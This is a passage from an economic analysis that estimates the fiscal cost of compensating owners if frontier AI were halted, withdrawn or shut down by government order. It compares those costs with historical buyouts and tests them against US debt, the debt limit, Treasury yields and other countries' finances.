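US GDP is about $33 trillion, so the same 5 percent would be about $1.65 trillion. If the payment was 4 percent of British GDP instead, the American equivalent would be about $1.3 trillion.

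Scaling by government spending gives an even higher figure. The US federal government spends about $7.4 trillion a year, and 40 percent of that is $3.0 trillion. The same share of the budget is a larger share of the economy today because US federal spending is about 22 percent of GDP, while British government spending in 1833 was about 11 or 12 percent.

| Method | Britain's £20 million today |
|---|---|
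| Adjusted for prices | $3bn |
| Same share of GDP, in Britain | $165–205bn |
| Same share of GDP, in the US | $1.3–1.65tn |
| Same share of central government spending, in the US | $3.0tn |

The largest figure is a thousand times the smallest, so anyone who quotes a historical payment "in today's money" should say how they converted it. Adjusting for inflation helps show what a slave owner could have bought with the money, but it is nearly useless for judging what a country could afford. The inflation-adjusted tobacco buyout was more than three times as large as Britain's payment to slave owners, but relative to the economy it was only about a fiftieth as large.

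Share of GDP is usually the best measure for a buyout, because it compares the payment with everything a country produces, which is what its government can tax. Share of the budget better shows how abruptly the government would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut other programs, but it depends on how much the state already does and how much of its spending is fixed. Half of British spending already went on the national debt, for example, so £20 million was about 80 percent of everything else the government spent.

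Some packages also rank differently on the two measures. Britain's nationalisations were larger than Russia's land payments relative to GDP but smaller relative to the budget, because the postwar British state spent a much larger share of GDP. The Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses loans that most never had to repay, was larger than TARP relative to GDP but smaller relative to the budget. Federal spending had more than doubled between 2008 and 2020, partly because of pandemic relief, including this program. Dividing an emergency payment by spending in the same year can therefore make the payment look too small. Using the previous year's budget would avoid this.

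### Where the AI totals fit

The next table shows the totals for AI as shares of US GDP and federal spending. It assumes that the United States pays the whole worldwide bill, which is nearly right on the market basis but probably overstates the US share on the cost basis.

| AI bill | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt, cost basis | $0.1–0.24tn | 0.3–0.7% | 1–3% |
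| Service withdrawal, cost basis | $0.55–0.87tn | 1.7–2.6% | 7–12% |
| Compute shutdown, cost basis | $1.1–1.2tn | 3.3–3.6% | 15–16% |
| Training halt, market basis | $1.3–3.3tn | 4–10% | 18–45% |
| Service withdrawal, market basis | $2.7–5.5tn | 8–17% | 36–74% |
| Compute shutdown, market basis | $3.2–5.9tn | 10–18% | 43–80% |

On the cost basis, the bill for a service withdrawal falls between TARP and the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If the United States paid only for its own sites, the bill would be 1.2 to 1.9 percent of GDP. Even a compute shutdown would cost slightly less, relative to the economy, than the Paycheck Protection Program did.

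As a share of GDP, a service withdrawal compensated at market value would cost at least one and a half times what Britain paid slave owners, and at the top of the range about as much as Russia's land payments. Every American package in the table was much smaller. If Congress followed the British rule of 1833 and paid 44 percent of market value, the bill would fall to between $1.2 trillion and $2.4 trillion, or 4 to 7 percent of GDP.

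The full-loss basis has no real equivalent among the past packages, because the first table includes only what governments paid and omits uncompensated losses.

Who receives the money also affects whether a legislature would approve it. The Congressional Research Service (2005) expected about 358,000 landlords and nearly 57,000 farmers to receive tobacco quota payments, which meant that many members of Congress had constituents who would benefit. In a service withdrawal on the market basis, between half and four-fifths of the money would go to the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those payments would be much harder to defend than the payments to landlords and farmers.

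### What the rescues recovered

The rescues look expensive in the first table because it counts money paid out. TARP used most of its money to buy shares or make loans, and the results varied widely.

| TARP money | Paid out | Gain or loss to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchases in banks | $205bn | $16bn gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40bn | $8bn gain |
| The insurer AIG | $68bn | $15bn loss |
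| Carmakers | $80bn | $12bn loss |
| Help for homeowners | $31bn | $31bn loss |

Smaller programs for financial markets account for the rest. The net cost was $31 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP. This result took luck as well as skill, since the Congressional Budget Office notes that the final cost was near the low end of what seemed possible at the start. The government made money on the banks because they survived and could buy back the shares it held. It lost everything it spent on the mortgage programs, which were mostly grants.

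Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid the Treasury $301.0 billion in dividends by 2019, according to FHFA, more than the $191.5 billion they had drawn. The U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) values the government's remaining stake at $374.5 billion on September 30, 2025. That value is less certain than the dividends already paid. It increased by $69 billion in a year because the companies' ordinary shares rose in price, and the Treasury received no cash dividends in 2024 or 2025.

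A government could hope for a similar result only if the AI companies stayed in business. After a training halt, Anthropic could still sell its existing models, so the government's shares might pay dividends or rise in value again. After a service withdrawal, Anthropic would have almost nothing to sell, and the government would lose its money unless it later lifted the ban.

The Paycheck Protection Program is therefore the closest recent American comparison. *The Great Pandemic Swindle*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that the government had forgiven 95 percent of the money it lent. The unrecovered part was about 3.6 percent of GDP, equivalent to $1.2 trillion in today's economy, which is about the cost-basis bill for a compute shutdown. The United States gave away that share of GDP within about a year, and its economy kept functioning. But interest rates were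 near zero in 2020, and Congress was trying to keep businesses open.

The program's speed added to its cost. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that officials had approved more than $525 billion of the $800 billion before they had a full process for catching fraud. An inspector general estimated potential fraud at about $64 billion, or 8 percent of the loans, according to Good Morning America. An AI buyout would have far fewer claimants, so fake companies would be less of a concern. Overlapping claims and optimistic valuations would be a bigger problem, and officials who had to pay within weeks would have little time to catch either.

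### Payments spread over decades

Measuring compensation as a share of one year's GDP ignores how long the government had to pay it. Russia's 734 million roubles were spread over 1861 to 1880, averaging about 37 million a year, less than 1 percent of GDP in each year. A market-basis bill for a service withdrawal would be a similar share of GDP in total, but if it were all due at once, that year's payment would be roughly twenty times as large relative to GDP as Russia's average annual payment.

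Delay also reduces the value of what owners receive. A tobacco quota owner was due $7 per pound of quota, in ten yearly payments of 70 cents. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those payments were worth about $5.40 at the start if the first came after a year. Comparing the full $7 with an immediate AI payment would therefore overstate the tobacco package by about 30 percent. The estimator should discount all payments to the same date before comparing them.

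The time a government takes to repay a debt is a poor measure of how burdensome it is. Newspapers often mention that Britain finished repaying the slavery loan only in 2015. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains that the government had combined the loan with later borrowing, which it eventually redeemed as part of a wider reorganisation of its debt. The government could have repaid the £20 million long before 2015, by which time the sum was trivial for the British state.

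### Lasting assets and chips

Land, mines and railways can earn money for generations, so a Russian landlord lost income that his grandchildren could have lived on. The owner of an AI chip loses only a few years of rent, because chips lose value quickly. If chips and networking equipment lose 35 percent of their value a year, hardware worth $700 billion at the end of November 2026 would be worth about $125 billion four years later, even without a government order.

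Owners of AI hardware therefore have a weaker claim to long-term compensation than the table might suggest. Their initial loss is still large because they bought so much of the equipment in 2026. But if the government paid them in ten yearly instalments, as it paid the tobacco growers, more than half of the payments would arrive after the existing chips would normally be obsolete, and taxpayers might well object to those payments.

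Fast depreciation also limits what the government could recover. The British state waited more than a decade to recover its money from Northern Rock's mortgages, but AI chips kept in storage would soon be worth very little. The government would have to rent them out for permitted uses almost immediately, at the low prices that would follow the withdrawal of frontier AI.

### Existing income and expected growth

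The old packages are also a poor precedent for paying expected profits, which make up most of the market-basis bill. They compensated Japanese samurai and Russian landlords for income they were already receiving. Under the Russian rule, Anthropic's compensation would be its yearly profit divided by 6 percent. Its adjusted operating profit of about $7.5 billion a year gives $125 billion, less than 11 percent of investors' valuation of the business. Its ordinary accounts show an operating loss, so compensation based on them would be zero.

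Anthropic's lawyers would say, with some justification, that the rule is absurd for a company whose revenue grew 45 percent in a single quarter. A landlord's dues were stable, so current income was a fair guide to future income. The British railways are a better precedent for the owners, because the government paid stock-market prices, which include whatever growth investors expect. But few investors in 1946 expected railways to grow much. None of the packages in the table shows whether a government would pay mainly for future growth.

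## Testing the bill against public finances

Fiscal capacity is how much a government can borrow or raise without losing lenders' confidence or needing cuts it is unwilling to make. The United States' finances matter most because it would pay almost all of a market-basis bill.

| US federal government | Fiscal year to September 30, 2026 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.40tn | 16.8% |
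| Spending | $7.40tn | 23.0% |
| Deficit | $1.99tn | 6.2% |
| Net interest | $1.05tn | 3.2% |
| Deficit before interest | $0.94tn | 2.9% |
| Debt held by the public | $32.2tn | 100% |

Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, reports the budget totals from Treasury figures, and Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*, reports the net interest figure. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP*, put the debt at 100.03 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of $32.2 trillion. This is below the current annual rate of about $33 trillion because the official ratio uses the fiscal year's average.

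Reported figures for the government's interest payments differ by $300 billion. The gross figure, $1.36 trillion, includes interest the Treasury credits to the government's own trust funds, such as Social Security. Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, quotes a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figure of $1.14 trillion, which presumably excludes trust fund interest but does not subtract the interest the government earns. Net interest does both, and is the right figure for testing what the government can afford.

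New borrowing costs more than existing debt, which carries an average rate of 3.53 percent. The ten-year Treasury yield, the usual benchmark, was 4.94 percent at the end of November (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield at 4.94%*, 2026) and back above 5 percent two days later (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026).

### The debt formula

Debt grows with the interest on it and with the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest. The economy that has to support the debt grows too, so economists follow the ratio between them:

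**debt ratio now = debt ratio a year ago × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) + primary deficit + one-off payments**

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. The last two terms are shares of GDP.

The formula works well for the past year. The debt ratio started at 99.4 percent, according to CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026). Interest averaged 3.53 percent, GDP grew by about 6 percent, and the primary deficit was 2.9 percent of GDP. The formula gives 99.4 × 1.0353 ÷ 1.06 + 2.9 = 100.0 percent. The government borrowed 6.2 percent of GDP, yet the debt ratio rose by less than one point because GDP growth was well above the interest rate.

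That help will probably fade. Real growth was only about 2 percent, and the rest was inflation. CBO's forecasts of debt in dollars and as a share of GDP imply that GDP will grow 3.9 percent a year until 2036, including inflation. The Treasury also has to refinance, at today's rates, more than $10 trillion of debt that matures within twelve months.

If the government eventually paid 5 percent interest on all its debt and GDP grew by 3.9 percent a year, it would need a primary surplus of about 1.1 percent of GDP to hold its debt at 100 percent of GDP. It now runs a primary deficit of 2.9 percent, so it would need to improve its budget balance by 4 percent of GDP, or $1.3 trillion a year. At today's average interest rate of 3.53 percent, the improvement would be about $820 billion a year. Both figures exclude the cost of an AI buyout.

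Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that real growth of 3 percent would be enough to fix the federal debt problem. With 2 percent inflation, nominal growth would match a 5 percent interest rate, so interest on existing debt would not raise the ratio of debt to GDP. But the primary deficit would still add nearly 3 percentage points to the ratio every year.

### One, three and twenty trillion dollars

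A bill of $1 trillion is close to the cost basis for a compute shutdown, and $3 trillion is near the bottom of the market-basis range for a service withdrawal. The $20 trillion figure is the initial fall in American shares in McCluskey's model. It is far too high as an estimate for a buyout, but it helps show at what point the bill would exceed what governments could pay.

| | $1tn | $3tn | $20tn |
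|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the debt ratio | 3.1 points | 9.3 points | 62 points |
| New debt ratio | 103% | 109% | 162% |
| Yearly interest at 5% | $50bn | $150bn | $1.0tn |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 0.9% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Lasting budget improvement, if yields stay the same | $11bn a year | $32bn a year | $210bn a year |
| Likely rise in yields | 0.06 points | 0.19 points | 1.2 points |
| Lasting budget improvement, with higher yields | $30bn a year | $95bn a year | $840bn a year |

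The budget improvement is the amount the government would need, on top of the $1.3 trillion, to hold the debt ratio steady at its new level. It is smaller than the interest because debt can grow as fast as the economy without raising the ratio. A $1 trillion debt can grow by $39 billion in a year when GDP grows by 3.9 percent, so only $11 billion of the $50 billion in interest has to come from taxes or spending cuts.

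The last two rows allow for the effect of extra debt on interest rates. CBO economists Gamber and Seliski estimated in *The Effect of Government Debt on Interest Rates* (2019) that each percentage point added to the debt ratio raises long-term rates by 0.02 to 0.03 points. The table uses the lower figure and assumes that the government eventually refinances all its debt at the higher rate. For a $3 trillion buyout, an extra 0.19 points on $35 trillion of debt costs about $65 billion a year, more than the buyout debt itself costs. At the higher figure, the improvement needed for a $3 trillion buyout would be about $125 billion a year.

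Those estimates come from gradual changes in debt that investors could foresee, and a sudden jump in debt could move yields further. But yields moved much more than the estimated effect in 2026, when the debt ratio hardly changed. They rose from the low 4s to 5.29 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributes the latest part of the increase to a stronger economy and its financing needs, disrupted energy supplies and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise. A $3 trillion buyout would probably affect yields less than the war with Iran did.

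A $3 trillion buyout would equal about eighteen months of deficits under existing plans. *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) shows debt reaching 108 percent of GDP by 2030 even without the buyout, so the buyout would bring forward four or five years of borrowing. To return the debt ratio to where it would otherwise have been over thirty years, the government would have to find about $117 billion in the first year and slightly more each year as the economy grew.

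A $20 trillion bill would nearly double the government's interest payments, and the improvement needed would be almost as large as the $917 billion defence budget. CBO expects debt to reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long Term Budget Outlook*. The payment would take debt most of the way to that level at once.

CBO's forecasts were also too optimistic about interest rates, since they assumed a ten-year yield of 4.1 percent for 2026. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculates that if yields stay about a point above the forecast, yearly interest will reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP. These figures match CBO's GDP forecast for 2036, although Ma dates them to the end of the decade. CBO forecasts $2.1 trillion in interest for 2036, so the government could face an extra $700 billion a year by then even without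 a buyout.

The withdrawal might also slow growth, an effect the table leaves out. Permanently losing half a percentage point of yearly growth would raise the improvement needed after a $3 trillion buyout by about $170 billion a year, which is more than the interest on the buyout. That loss is larger than what AI adds to yearly growth by 2030 in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues. But slower growth usually brings lower interest rates. McCluskey expects a pause to lower both growth and interest rates, so the gap between them might not change much.

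### How much the Treasury can sell in a quarter

The Treasury borrowed $742 billion from private investors between July and September and plans to borrow $800 billion between January and March, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026). If it also borrowed the full price of the buyout between January and March, its total borrowing for the quarter would rise to $1.8 trillion for the smallest of the three sums, $3.8 trillion for the middle one and nearly $21 trillion for the largest.

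The most the federal government has borrowed in a single quarter is $2.75 trillion, between April and June 2020, when Congress was paying for pandemic relief. That was about 13 percent of the year's GDP, and the same share today would be about $4.1 trillion. Relative to GDP, a $3 trillion buyout in one quarter would therefore be just within what the market has handled before. But conditions were more favorable in 2020, when the ten-year yield was below 1 percent and the Federal Reserve bought Treasury debt worth about a third of what the government borrowed that quarter. The Federal Reserve is now raising interest rates.

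Regular sales of notes and bonds would raise the money too slowly. According to *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster*, the November sale offered $125 billion of securities, but $97 billion of that replaced maturing debt and only $28 billion was new cash. As in 2020, the Treasury would have to rely mainly on bills, which it repays within a year.

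Financing the buyout with Treasury bills would leave taxpayers more exposed to rising interest rates. The Treasury has already been replacing long-term debt with short-term debt, which James Sullivan of JPMorgan compared to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". If the Treasury financed $3 trillion with bills and short-term rates then rose by one percentage point, annual interest would be $30 billion higher within a year.

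The government could make a first payment from its cash without borrowing, but it could probably spare a few hundred billion dollars at most, and it would soon have to borrow to rebuild the balance. It held $984 billion in cash at the end of September and needs most of that for ordinary bills. Its October deficit was $409 billion, partly because payments due on November 1 went out early.

### The debt limit and Congress

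Federal law caps total federal debt at $41.1 trillion. The cap covers both the $32.2 trillion held by the public and what the government owes its own trust funds. *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026) puts the debt that counts towards the limit at $40.62 trillion and its recent growth at $8 billion a day. That leaves the Treasury room to borrow about $480 billion more, which would last two months at that pace.

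Even the cost-basis bill for a service withdrawal, at $550 billion to $870 billion, would exceed the room left under the debt limit. Congress would have to raise the limit by at least $520 billion to pay $1 trillion, and by at least $2.5 trillion to pay $3 trillion, on top of whatever the government needed for its normal deficits.

Forecasters expect the Treasury to reach the debt limit soon in any case. Bank of America's analysts think this could happen as early as February 2027 (Ma, 2026, *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected*), and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, expects it in February or March. The Treasury can then use "extraordinary measures", such as delaying payments into retirement funds. The think tank expects these to last six to nine months, with money running out around October 2027 (Rainey, 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). An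 emergency withdrawal in the summer of 2027 would therefore come when the Treasury had almost no room to borrow.

A higher debt limit would let the Treasury borrow more, but under the Constitution it can spend money only if Congress has passed a law providing it. One such law already provides money for court judgments against the government, through a permanent account called the Judgment Fund. Owners who won a claim under the Fifth Amendment could in principle collect from it without a new vote in Congress. But they might wait years for a judgment, and the Treasury would still have to borrow within the debt limit to pay them.

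Congress has been struggling with much smaller sums. Rosenberg and Rainey describe serious doubts in October that Republicans could agree on an extra $350 billion for defence. By December 1, Congress was ten days from a possible fourth government shutdown in two years.

Congress can act much faster in an emergency. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives voted down TARP, and the S&P 500 fell nearly 9 percent. Four days later the House approved a revised version, which also raised the debt limit by $700 billion. A law on AI could likewise fund a buyout and raise the debt limit together. But the 2008 vote followed weeks of visible panic, and an AI danger that only experts understood might not frighten legislators as much.

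### How much debt a rich country can carry

Economists have proposed limits ranging from 90 percent of GDP to well over 200 percent, and some doubt that a fixed limit exists.

Later work has weakened the case for the lowest of these figures. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010) found that countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP grew much more slowly, with average growth slightly below zero in the rich countries it studied since 1945. Three years later, Herndon, Ash and Pollin found a spreadsheet error, missing data and an unusual weighting of countries. Their corrected average for the high-debt countries was 2.2 percent. These countries still grew more slowly than others, but growth did not drop sharply at 90 percent, and slow growth can also cause high debt.

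In *Fiscal Space* (2010), Ostry, Ghosh and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund instead estimated debt limits from how governments had responded to rising debt. Governments usually raised taxes or cut spending enough to control debt at moderate levels. As debt rose further, they managed smaller and smaller budget improvements, until interest grew faster than they could respond. The limit is the debt ratio at which that happens, which they estimated at roughly 150 to 250 percent of GDP for most rich countries.

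Their results had a mixed record. They found little or no room for more debt in Greece, Portugal, Italy and Japan. Greece and Portugal soon needed international rescues, and Italy came close. But Japan, which had by far the most debt of the four, went on borrowing cheaply for more than a decade.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2023) that US federal debt could reach at most about 200 percent of GDP, and thought 175 percent a more plausible limit. The estimate is based on how much debt investors would hold if they expected future taxes or spending cuts to stabilise it eventually. If they stopped expecting that, a debt crisis could come at a much lower ratio.

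Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was less worried in *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019). He noted that the US government had usually paid an interest rate below the economy's growth rate. Under those conditions, a government can borrow once, never raise taxes to repay the money, and still see the debt shrink relative to GDP. His argument was persuasive when the ten-year yield was under 3 percent and is weaker at 5 percent, although last year's growth of 6 percent was still higher.

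Much of the disagreement is about who buys the debt. Japan's households and banks save a great deal and hold most of their government's bonds, while the United States relies more on foreign investors. The dollar's role in world trade gives those investors a reason to hold Treasury debt, but nobody knows how much they would hold. It also matters whether a country's central bank can create the currency the government borrows in. Italy borrows in euros, which it cannot create, and its ten-year yield passed 7 percent in November 2011, when its debt was about 120 percent of GDP. The Federal Reserve can always buy Treasury debt, so the danger for the United States is more likely to be inflation than outright default.

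Economists also have to guess how future politicians will behave. The US could stabilise its debt by raising taxes to the level of many European countries, but economists cannot determine from the data whether Congress would do so.

A buyout of $1 trillion or $3 trillion would leave the debt ratio far below the 175 percent limit that Penn Wharton finds plausible. A $20 trillion buyout would raise the ratio to 162 percent, and on present policies it would probably pass 175 percent within about three years. With that buyout, more than half of the debt would be new or due for refinancing within a year, so higher yields would quickly raise the government's interest costs.

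### Paying during a crisis

All these sums assume the rest of the budget stays the same. But an order to withdraw frontier AI would probably lower share prices and investment just as the bill arrived.

Federal revenue is sensitive to the stock market. The dot-com crash is the closest comparison, because investors had been paying for growth in a new technology. American shares lost nearly half their value, and capital gains tax revenue fell from about $127 billion on gains made in 2000 to $49 billion on those made in 2002. That fall in revenue was about 0.8 percent of GDP, equivalent to $250 billion a year now. If revenue fell in the same proportion to share prices again, the immediate 27.8 percent drop in McCluskey's model would cost the government about $140 billion a year, almost as much as the interest on a $3 trillion buyout.

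Total revenue fell 12 percent between fiscal years 2000 and 2003, and 18 percent between 2007 and 2009. Tax cuts explain part of both declines. Similar percentage declines today would reduce revenue by $650 billion to $970 billion a year. Furman's estimate of lost output suggests a far smaller loss. If GDP were $170 billion to $250 billion below its previous path and the government collected its usual 17 percent of GDP, revenue would fall by $30 billion to $40 billion, before counting capital gains.

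Some of the buyout money would return to the government as tax. Founders and employees who received their shares for almost nothing would owe tax on most of what the government paid them, unless Congress exempted it. Large investors such as pension funds and foreign owners would owe much less.

Banks, private credit funds or suppliers that had lent to AI companies might need rescuing in the same weeks, and laid-off workers would claim benefits. In fiscal 2009 the deficit rose from 3.1 to 9.8 percent of GDP, as revenue fell sharply and the government paid for rescues and a stimulus. The same increase as a share of GDP would now be about $2.2 trillion, twice the cost-basis bill for a compute shutdown.

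The next table compares a calm year with a crisis that bad. In both cases the government also runs its usual deficit of $2 trillion and pays 5 percent interest on the buyout. GDP grows by 3.9 percent in the calm year and 2 percent in the crisis.

| Debt ratio after one year | Calm year | Crisis like 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| No buyout | 102% | 111% |
| $1tn buyout | 105% | 114% |
| $3tn buyout | 112% | 120% |
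| $20tn buyout | 165% | 175% |

The crisis adds about 9 points to the ratio of debt to GDP, whether the buyout is $1 trillion or $3 trillion. The buyout itself adds about 3 points at $1 trillion and about 9 at $3 trillion, so a planner who tests only the compensation bill will miss a large part of the strain. The government also has less room to borrow than it did in 2008, when its debt was 39 percent of GDP.

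### Would yields fall or rise?

Investors who sell shares in a panic often buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. A fall of one percentage point would save the government more than $100 billion in a year on the debt it has to refinance, and a rise of one point would cost it just as much. That amount would pay the interest on a $2 trillion buyout.

The record so far suggests that Treasury yields would fall. In 2008, the ten-year yield fell from about 4 percent in mid-October to just over 2 percent in mid-December, even as the government borrowed heavily for rescues. Recent trouble in AI shares has had a milder effect in the same direction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds Against $6 Billion Target* (2026) reports that Treasury yields dropped to their lowest point of the day on November 17, 2026, as technology shares fell. Yields rose on December 1,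 when a rebound in shares reduced demand for safe assets, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

A withdrawal would also free money that AI companies had been borrowing and spending. If American businesses stopped much of the $840 billion a year they spend on data centres, investors would have to put their savings elsewhere, and Treasury debt would be an obvious choice. Owners who received compensation would also need somewhere to invest it.

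The Treasury market was less reassuring in March 2020. The ten-year yield fell to a record low of 0.54 percent on March 9. Then investors who needed cash began selling even Treasury debt. Hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money sold too, and the yield more than doubled to 1.18 percent by March 18. The Federal Reserve ended the disorder by buying Treasury debt, increasing its holdings by about $1.7 trillion between mid-March and the end of June.

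Yields can also rise because investors dislike a policy. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most imports, investors sold American shares and Treasury bonds at the same time. Share prices fell, and the ten-year yield rose from about 4.0 to 4.5 percent within a week.

Britain had a worse experience in 2022. On September 23 the new government announced £45 billion a year of tax cuts, about 1.8 percent of GDP, with no plan to pay for them and no forecast from the official budget watchdog. It had also just promised expensive energy subsidies, debt was close to 100 percent of GDP, inflation was near 10 percent, and the Bank of England was raising interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by about a percentage point within days.

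Pension funds made the fall in bond prices worse. Many had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds, and when prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-term bonds over thirteen days but needed to buy only £19.3 billion to stop the cycle. The government reversed most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation after 44 days in office.

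The same share of American GDP would be about $580 billion, less than the middle of the cost-basis range for a service withdrawal. But the British tax cuts would have been permanent, and losing 1.8 percent of GDP every year is much harder to finance than a one-off buyout payment of 3 percent.

The US today resembles Britain in 2022 in some worrying ways. Its debt is about 100 percent of GDP, its central bank is raising rates, and investors are worried about deficits. The government therefore has good reason to publish, on the day of the order, an official estimate of the bill, a ceiling on it and a plan for covering the interest. If the bill were about $1 trillion, yields would be more likely to fall than rise. If it were $3 trillion, the direction of yields would depend heavily on whether investors believed the bill would not grow further.

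The Federal Reserve could calm a disorderly market, as it and the Bank of England have done before, but it would find it harder to finance the buyout. The Bank of England kept its purchases brief because it was fighting inflation, and the Federal Reserve would have the same reason to stop early.

### Taiwan, South Korea, the European Union and China

For Taiwan and South Korea, lost income would be a much bigger problem than compensation, because their companies make chips and own few of the data centres that an order would close.

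Taiwan's government owes only about a quarter of GDP, so it could borrow a good deal more. But its economy is unusually dependent on one company, TSMC, whose 2025 sales were about $122 billion, or roughly 14 percent of Taiwan's GDP. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 58 percent of those sales, so losing half of it would remove sales equal to 4 percent of GDP. Taiwan could probably support workers and smaller suppliers through such a slump. It could not compensate TSMC's shareholders, because the company was worth more than Taiwan's yearly GDP at the start of 2026. Most of the shareholders are foreign, which would make paying them even harder to justify.

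South Korea has already had a small version of this problem. Memory prices collapsed in 2023, Samsung and SK Hynix made large losses on chips, and corporate tax revenue fell sharply. Total tax revenue that year was 56 trillion won, or 14 percent, below budget. The shortfall was more than 2 percent of GDP, although a weak property market also contributed. Chip exports reached $173 billion in 2025, about 9 percent of GDP, and memory prices have risen steeply since then, so the country has more to lose now. Government debt is about half of GDP, which leaves reasonable room to borrow through a bad year or two.

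The European Union would owe little on the cost basis. The US and China have about 82 percent of the world's AI computing. If the EU had half of the rest, a generous assumption, its share of a service withdrawal would be $50 billion to $80 billion, or at most 0.4 percent of its GDP of about $20 trillion. But the member states, whose finances vary widely, would each pay for their own sites. Italy and France already owe well over 100 percent of GDP and cannot create euros. Ireland has much less debt, but about ten companies, most of them American technology and drug firms, pay more than half of its corporation tax. A fall in those companies' profits could hurt the Irish budget more than any compensation bill.

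China has a tenth of the world's AI computing, so its cost-basis bill for a service withdrawal would be $55 billion to $87 billion, or less than half a percent of GDP. The Chinese state's debt, including that of local governments' financing companies, exceeds 100 percent of GDP. But the state borrows mainly from domestic banks, many of which it owns, and its ten-year yield was below 2 percent at the start of 2026. It also owns or influences many of the companies involved, so it could decide to pay them much less.

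## Ways of paying that reduce or spread the bill

The totals so far are for a permanent buyout, paid all at once. A government that can't afford this has other choices, though many of them only move the cost to a later year or onto someone else.

### Paying owners to keep assets idle

A government that wants only a pause can pay owners to switch off their data centres while retaining ownership. A fair payment is a rent that leaves the owner no worse off for waiting. Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison (2005), in *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*, explain that a rent covers depreciation, a return on the money tied up in the asset, and sometimes an allowance for expected changes in its price.

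Suppose a company's chips are worth $100 million today and will be worth $65 million in a year. The company loses $35 million by waiting. If similar investments earn 8 percent, it also gives up the $8 million it could have made by selling the chips and investing the money. It therefore needs $43 million at the end of the year. In general:

**yearly payment = capital value × (required return + depreciation rate)**

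The depreciation rate here already includes the fall in price as newer chips come out, so a separate allowance for that would pay owners twice.

The world's AI hardware was worth about $700 billion at the end of November and loses roughly 35 percent of its value a year. Buildings and power equipment were worth $400 billion and lose about 5 percent a year. With a required return of 8 percent, the first year of a compute shutdown would cost $353 billion, of which $301 billion is for the hardware and $52 billion for the buildings and power equipment. The second year's payment would fall to $245 billion because the assets would be worth less by then. A two-year shutdown would therefore cost $598 billion.

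| Length of stop | Payment in the last year | Present value of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $353bn | $327bn |
| 2 years | $245bn | $537bn |
| 4 years | $127bn | $769bn |
| 6 years | $75bn | $881bn |
| 8 years | $51bn | $945bn |
| 10 years | $39bn | $985bn |

A government that bought the assets could resell them, so its net cost would be the stranded value. For a compute shutdown, that is $890 billion to $1.0 trillion, and paying to keep the assets idle would cost more than that after six to eleven years. After a service withdrawal, other users would buy the chips, so buying and reselling would cost $450 billion to $725 billion. Paying to keep everything idle would cost more than that after one and a half to three and a half years.

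These sums depend on the payment falling each year. If the contract fixed it at the first year's $353 billion, the government would within four years have paid more than the assets were worth, and it still would not own them.

Owners would probably ask for market rent instead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price of the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The government could reply that a worldwide stop would also slow the development of new chips, so existing chips would hold their value better and 35 percent a year would be too generous.

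Germany has paid power companies in a similar way. Starting in 2016, it took 2.7 gigawatts of plants that burn lignite (brown coal) off the market and put each on standby for four years, with permanent closure planned afterward, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Lignite closure*. The European Commission (2016) approved €1.6 billion for the eight plants, and Enerdata reports that the money compensated the operators for lost profits. That is about €150 million per gigawatt for each year of standby. The AI payment would be $9 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt in the first year, more than fifty times as much.

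The German public got backup power for its money, but an idle data centre provides no similar benefit, so the payments could soon become unpopular. The payments would satisfy data-centre owners and their lenders, but not developers such as Anthropic, which own few chips and would lose their customers during the pause.

### Paying in bonds or instalments

A government can also pay owners in newly issued bonds instead of cash, so the Treasury doesn't have to find buyers for trillions of dollars of debt within weeks. But the bonds would still count towards the debt limit, and many owners would sell them, pushing up yields much as ordinary borrowing would.

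Paying the owners in bonds reduces the bill only if the bonds pay less than the market interest rate. If market yields were 5 percent, $1 trillion of thirty-year bonds paying 3 percent would sell for about $690 billion. The government would save about $310 billion, and the owners would lose the same amount.

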